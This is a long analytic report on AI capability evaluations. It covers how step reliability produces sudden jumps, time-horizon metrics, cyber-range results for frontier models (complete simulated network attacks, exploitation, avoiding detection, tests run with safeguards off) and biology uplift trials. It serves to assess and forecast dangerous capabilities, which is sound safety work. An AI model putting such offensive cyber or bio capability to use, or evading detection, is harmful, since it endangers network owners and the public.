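Recovering from errors raises the effective reliability of each step. If a model fails one step in ten but repairs half of its failures, each step is 95% reliable. If it repairs 80% of them, each step is 98% reliable, and the model's chance of completing 32 steps rises from 19% to 52%. So better error correction can produce the same steep climb even if the model's success rate on first attempts doesn't improve.

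Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions by giving models a list of words with a number for each, naming one word per turn, and asking for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15.

Part of the problem was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns lowered accuracy at turn 100, even in larger models, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. This weakness makes it harder to recover from an error, though that doesn't matter on tasks that a single error ruins.

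Making a task longer can make each step harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open-weight models a task and a version of it with twice as many steps, then compared their accuracy on the opening steps the versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version in all four experiments, apparently in large part because its prompt contained longer lists. A tester who measured reliability on a short task and put it into the formula would therefore underestimate both the chance of recovering from mistakes and the difficulty that length adds. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and the tester could not easily tell which was larger.

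### Estimating a time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed experts on a range of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of its chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

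The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on why models fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) treats a task as a chain of steps with a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task then has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Under this assumption, the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)).

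*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative that fits the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's chess rating. If h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the task's length, the chance of success is h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR's figures are inconclusive. METR first estimated the time horizons of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 and 15 minutes, which makes the shorter 25% of the longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's revised figures as about 55 and 20 minutes, or 36%.

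The two accounts differ on what happens to a task of fixed length as the horizon grows. The horizon doubles with each row of this table.

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Success if tasks are chains of steps | Success if length is a difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0.4% | 11% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% |
| 2 times | 25% | 33% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 71% | 67% |
| A quarter | 84% | 80% |

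Even when time horizons double steadily, models can therefore go from usually failing a particular task to usually completing it within very few releases. The upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the 50% time horizon from 293 to 719 minutes. For a typical eight-hour task, that would raise the chance of success from 32% to 63% if a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, or from 38% to 60% if its length acts as a difficulty rating.

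Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the chance of failure per minute seems to fall as tasks get longer. Ord accepted this. Models therefore probably do better than the chain account predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. This moves the estimates towards the right-hand column.

Zhao objects that the curve cannot show what happens within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate, so the average is 50%. If the failure rate within each kind is constant over time, success on two-hour tasks is 81% for the easy kind and 1% for the hard kind, an average of 41%. The chain account would predict 25% from the one-hour average, so models appear to fail less as they go on, even though their failure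 rate on each kind of task has not changed.

The averaged curve is gentle partly because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Success on a specific dangerous task could rise much more steeply than the published curve suggests, and at a different horizon, which matters for setting safety thresholds.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

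### Jumps that scoring does not explain

Some jumps come from changes in how developers build or use a model, and changing how we score the model won't remove them. Training methods are one cause. Wei and colleagues describe a technique that trains models to follow written instructions. At first it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only those near 100 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model, and a different training method let a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones in human ratings. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on current training methods and can fall quickly.

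A new tool can have an even sharper effect. Suppose a model is 99% reliable at every step of a 32-step task except one, a long calculation it always gets wrong, so it never finishes the task. If a calculator makes that step 99% reliable too, the same model finishes 72% of the time. Kwa and colleagues list better use of tools among the main reasons that time horizons have grown, along with greater reliability and adapting to mistakes.

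Success on long tasks also depends on how much computing power a model uses when it runs. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a version of the running-total task where they had to do all the steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably manage more than six steps when it answered directly, while R1, a version trained to reason first, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176, about five times as many as the next-best model. A test that allows little computing power can therefore miss abilities that a user with more of it would find. AISI limits how much text models can process in its cyber time-horizon tests, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

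Abrupt changes also occur during training. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads, components that let a model notice a repeated sequence and predict what comes next. In one set of models, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' use of earlier text improved sharply in the same period, though the overall loss showed only a small bump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several measures, including word length and vocabulary. Because these measures are continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the breaks.

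A smooth average can hide many such jumps. Barez and colleagues discuss a theory that models learn separate skills abruptly but at different times. If a model learned 1,000 equally important skills this way, each would raise the average by a tenth of a percent, and the average would appear to rise smoothly.

Inspecting a model's internals might give earlier warning. In a phenomenon called grokking, a small model memorises its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeeds. Researchers who examined such models found that the general solution had been growing gradually before the sudden success. But they knew what to look for because they had already studied the finished model. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective. They report more success with training small models further on a task and seeing how much sooner the ability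 appears. This method has predicted whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

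## What tests of cyber capability show

Computer security is a good place to look for sudden success on long tasks, because researchers have tested many models on both short exercises and complete simulated attacks. Models did much better than earlier results had suggested twice in 2026, first with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and then with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

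### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete by itself, based on the time a human expert would need. In each self-contained task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and those estimates could be too high or too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, which means it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

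Models may process only 2.5 million tokens of text per task, compared with 100 million in the institute's longer simulations. This limit probably makes growth in capability look slower than it is, because newer models benefit most from extra tokens.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, a rate that also appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. That change raises the implied growth in a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

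Skill at software tasks grew at almost the same pace as cyber skill. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, also at 80% reliability. So up to February 2026, there was no sign that cyber skill was growing faster than the programming ability it draws on.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of the institute's cyber trends. The institute could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were also too short to measure how far ahead the models were, because a model with a horizon of 15 hours and one with a horizon of 50 could both get perfect scores on the longest tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take more than eight. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute removed the token limit.

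### Average steps and complete attacks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers see whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, only 38% more, but it completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which Opus 4.6 had never done.

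AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before. A developer that tested only once per named model would have missed this improvement.

Mythos Preview's advance looks gradual in the average and sudden in the number of complete runs, but the number of complete runs is the less precise measure. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would have had all three successes by chance about one time in ten. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because six earlier models had made 40 attempts between them with the full token allowance, and none had finished. The size of the jump is much less certain, because 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success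 rate from 7% to 65%.

In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines the figures from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the earlier ones. The last column gives the expected share of complete runs if all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first step the model failed.

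| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs | Expected if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 in 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 in 10 | 46% |
| Strongest US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 | 80% |

Models finished less often than expected in every row. Ten runs per model are too few to show why, but a few unusually hard steps near the end of the range would fit the pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar pattern earlier in the attack, where the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

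Scores don't always jump suddenly when a test counts only complete runs. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, also gives no credit for partial success, but it averages results over ten different scenarios. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on it, Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7%. Averaging smooths the rise, as it does for time horizons, but the owner of a particular network faces something closer to a single scenario.

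### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index of cyber capability, using the same kind of statistical model as its general index. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

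On the old trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026 rather than in April. Plans based on a correct extrapolation of that trend would still have been more than half a year late.

Some observers doubted that Mythos Preview represented a jump, because GPT-5.5 seemed just as good. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step range in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came out within a few weeks, although Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model.

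Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked so similar. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the first tests were also close to saturation, so two strong models could both score near the maximum even if one was much better. Newer, harder tests showed a wide gap in the models' ability to exploit flaws. On the 32-step range, the later figures were 6 in 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5.

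### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's cyber index measure exploitation, often by giving the model a known flaw to start from, so the seven-month lead is mainly in exploiting flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives similar evidence. Opus 4.6 exploited flaws it had found in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, though in a test set-up that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed them.

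It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Companies with access to it reported many more serious flaws that spring than in 2025, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work. Suppose an old model finds 10 flaws per $1 million spent, and a new one finds 12. A company that raises its spending from $1 million to $10 million when it switches models will find 120 flaws instead of 10, even though the new model is only 20% better.

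Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated test that isolates this skill. The nearest is an internal Anthropic benchmark in which a model must find flaws and then exploit them, with partial credit for making a program crash. Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a publicised flaw is easier than finding it first, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview.

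Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is a poor test for distinguishing an excellent flaw-finder from a good one, because it may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, whose Firefox code is much larger, judged Mythos Preview as capable as elite security researchers, though Mozilla also received free credits from Anthropic.

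Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false alarms there were. Epoch AI links this to skill at exploitation, since a model that can exploit a suspected flaw shows that the flaw is real. People then waste less time on false reports, so a jump in exploitation skill could make the search for flaws more productive even if the model is no better at spotting them.

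### Was the jump special to cyber?

If the April jump was part of a general advance, a general capability index should have shown it too.

Anthropic's own figures point to a general advance. The system card introduces Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones. Comparing the slopes, it found that general capability was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break between the two groups.

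This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The trend lines are based on only a few models, and Anthropic says the error bars for Mythos Preview are large because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Outsiders can't check how many of them involve coding or security, and if many do, the general trend partly reflects cyber capability.

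METR's software tasks show a smaller departure from trend. When AISI added Mythos Preview to those results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. But adding one model cannot move a fitted line far, so this does not rule out a large jump.

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the standard GPT-5.5 is about a month behind the straight-line trend through record-setting models, and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro is about a month ahead. Each score is uncertain by two or three months of progress either way. So GPT-5.5 was about on trend in general capability and perhaps slightly above trend in cyber.

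The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, rather than from training aimed at it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the institute saw the gains as extending beyond one family of models. Two companies' models improved sharply within weeks of each other, which would be unlikely if each improvement had depended on its own special training for cyber.

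Kimi K3 fits this pattern less well. Its general score of 157.3 is close to GPT-5.5's 158.7 and only about five points below the best score at the time, a gap of four or five months at the usual pace of progress. Yet on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws, UK AISI and CAISI found that it never achieved full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. Perhaps skill at exploitation rises very steeply over those last few points of general capability, or perhaps the leading American companies had trained their models in ways that Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, had not. Either way, a regulator who relied on the general index would have badly misjudged how Kimi K3 compared with the strongest models at exploitation.

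The April results most likely mean that general capability rose faster than usual and skill at exploitation rose even faster. Part of the extra rise may come from the design of the tests, since the benchmarks that contributed most to Epoch AI's result include the two simulated ranges, where success depends on completing a long chain of steps.

### Later models, up to December 2026

Mythos 5, released in June, scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. The next large jump came between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

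Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. The gains were uneven across the levels of expected difficulty that Irregular had assigned in advance.

| Challenges or skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
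| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so experts' predictions of difficulty are a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The last row, which matters more for judging harm, shows that one upgrade more than doubled success on multi-stage attacks but left the ability to avoid detection unchanged, so even the skills within cyber capability do not all improve together.

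noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model came last among those compared on a broad test of expert knowledge and third on an index of coding agents, but was well ahead of the others in offensive security. The autumn jump therefore looks more specific to cyber than the April one.

In December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was sharper here than on Irregular's challenges, where GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

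*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and that its chief executive said they had expected it to last much longer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Even after a model succeeds on every run, later models can still improve on its time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had a 100% success rate, but the median successful run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. That cut the cost of a complete attack on this network by about 60%, which would matter to anyone who wanted to attack many networks at once.

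The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and ordinary users cannot turn these off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team is probably the most important of these differences, because the Astra model that Irregular tested was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

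Testers also disagree about well-defended targets. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". Experts also led OpenAI's assessments, and they may have got more out of the model than a standard set of challenges would.

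### Which tests still measure anything

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". By December 2026, many of the cyber tests were saturated.

| Test | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, security competition puzzles | 100% | Mythos Preview |
| SCONE-Bench, flawed blockchain contracts | 100% | Mythos Preview |
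| AISI's six longest short-form tasks | 100% | Mythos Preview |
| ExploitBench, known flaws | 100% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Zero Energy range | 12 of 12 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| CyScenarioBench | 59% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym, known flaws | 42% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with recent flaws | 39% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Irregular's real-system challenges | 38% | GPT-6 Astra |

Some of these tests leave less room for improvement than their scores suggest. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow full success, so a score of 42% is about two-thirds of the achievable maximum.

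A perfect score can also exaggerate a model's ability. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's training data might have included the software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The model's score fell from 100% to 39%. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder, but its size suggests that the original score was partly due to memorization.

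Saturation affects how smooth progress appears. On Irregular's short exercises in attacking networks, the upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised success from 94% to 100%, which looks like a small improvement. On the multi-stage scenarios, it raised success by 32 percentage points. An old test hides a jump in capability because scores are already near the maximum. Scores on a new test can still rise a lot, which can make the next model's progress look abrupt. To tell whether cyber skill is speeding up, a regulator has to compare models on a test where neither scores near the maximum, and few such tests were left by the end of 2026.

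## What biology and chemistry uplift studies show

A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, so a cyber test can measure the whole attack. Biological or chemical harm requires somebody to do physical work, so the important measure is how much better that person does with a model than without one. Models have beaten trained biologists on some written tests since early 2024. The evidence that they help people in a laboratory is much weaker, and the largest trial found no significant effect on its main outcome.

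### Expert scores on written tests

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. In 2022, models scored about 23% in biology, roughly 40% below the experts' average. A model first beat the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best score was about 61%, which was 60% above their average. Chemistry scores were behind but catching up quickly.

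In mid-2024, models overtook experts at troubleshooting experiments from written descriptions, and in mid-2025 they did so from images. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Overtaking experts did not make models suddenly more dangerous, since a model that scores 39% on AISI's biology questions is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 37%.

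There is little evidence on chemistry beyond such tests. Anthropic relied on two experts who probed Claude Mythos Preview to assess its chemical risks, and ran no controlled trial. All the human trials below are in biology.

### Ratios, differences and odds

Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference. If 5% of people succeed at a task without AI and 10% succeed with it, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 5 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 80% also has a ratio of 2, but the difference is 40 points, which means eight times as many added successes. Estimating the added harm therefore requires either the difference or both the ratio and the starting rate.

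Many studies report a third measure, the odds ratio, which compares two groups' odds of success (successes divided by failures). AISI found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would imply that 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate, not 4.7. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare.

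Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. A new model might add very little compared with last year's, even if the total uplift since 2023 is large.

### The trials of 2024

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published early trials that assessed written plans. RAND found that people who planned a hypothetical biological attack with chatbots did about as well as people with only the internet, though the models' refusals slowed some of the chatbot users. OpenAI tested a less restricted version of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence about current risk.

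### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

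Participants worked alone on five tasks, each with a stated goal but no instructions on how to reach it. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for the work of making a virus, and the main outcome was whether a person completed all three. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

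Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (80% with models, 63% without).

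Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and they put the chance of any benefit at 85.5%. Their estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35). They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

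They also split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the final step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are far from independent, because anyone who drops out early in a task also misses its later steps, so an early lead tends to persist. Still, the analysis puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

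If people using AI models get through more steps of a long task but don't finish it more often, success rates may be about to climb. The same result would appear if models never helped with the hardest steps.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so chance could easily have reversed the result. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

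The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups when completion rates were this low. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

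The result is more informative as a difference between the two groups. A standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval from about 10 percentage points worse with models to about 7 points better. That excludes both the 22-point gain the trial was designed to detect and the 15-point gain that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted (from 12% without models to 27% with them). So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let large numbers of novices do this work. It can't rule out a rise from 6% to 12%, which might matter a great deal if many people tried.

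The same participants also tended to succeed at both virus production and DNA assembly. Participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells, so anyone who succeeded at both had completed the core sequence. If the two successes had been independent, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have done both. The actual rates were two to three times as high, so some participants were evidently much more able or persistent than others. An average over all novices is therefore a poor guide to how models affected the strongest ones, and nine completions are too few to study them separately.

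The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks. Completing all three core tasks would therefore not have shown that a novice could carry out a whole project unaided.

### The same models on computer-based tasks

Models of the same generation made a large difference when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

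Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to over 17%.

Novices with models beat the expert average on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a virology test they scored 28%, against 22% for experts and 5% for novices with only the internet. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people did most of the written tests, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals.

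On one long virology problem, the internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this explains why models didn't help. If so, much of the uplift on the other sets may have come from models helping people find the right information. Refusals by the models and a missing section of the instructions also affected the results on the virology problem, so they are weak evidence.

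Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the only other laboratory trial with published counts, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day task. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

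After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had finished. The paper gives the internet group's total as three of five, but the successes it describes, one and then one more, add up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates are probably too high for both groups. The pilot mainly showed that such a trial is feasible.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has tested whether models help people who already know biology, again without lab work. For Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

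The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet. In an earlier trial, biologists with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. But they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may not mean that Opus 4.6 was worse. Mythos Preview running alone averaged 4.0, about the same as the biologists who used it.

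Even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best with Opus 4.6. The average can improve while nobody succeeds because a successful protocol must get all 18 points right. If the points were equally hard and independent, an average of 6.6 failures would mean a 0.03% chance of a protocol with none, and an average of 4.3 would mean a 0.7% chance. Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and at 1.8 the chance would be 15%. A few more improvements of the same size could therefore take the share of complete protocols from almost none to a substantial minority.

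On a more open-ended task, newer models seem no more helpful than earlier ones. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical catastrophe, and the graders found no plan that was both heavily improved by the model and likely to work. They judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. Yet Mythos Preview scored 57% on a multiple-choice virology test, against 48% for Opus 4.6 and 22% for experts, which alone would have suggested better plans.

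| Study | Participants | Models from | Compared with | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 36 people of mixed experience | 2023 | Internet | Quality of written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | 2023 | Internet | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | +0.88 for biologists, +0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Late 2024 | Internet | Laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 |
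| AISI | Non-experts | By October 2025 | Internet | Feasible written protocol | Odds ratio 4.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Internet | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 5% to over 17%, odds ratio 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Internet | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists with doctorates | 2026 | Internet and an older model | Critical failures in a written protocol, out of 18 | 4.3 against 6.6 with the older model |

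### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The obvious explanation for the contrast between screen and laboratory is that laboratory work depends on practical know-how that text can't supply, and some of the evidence fits. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. In an early set-up of the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

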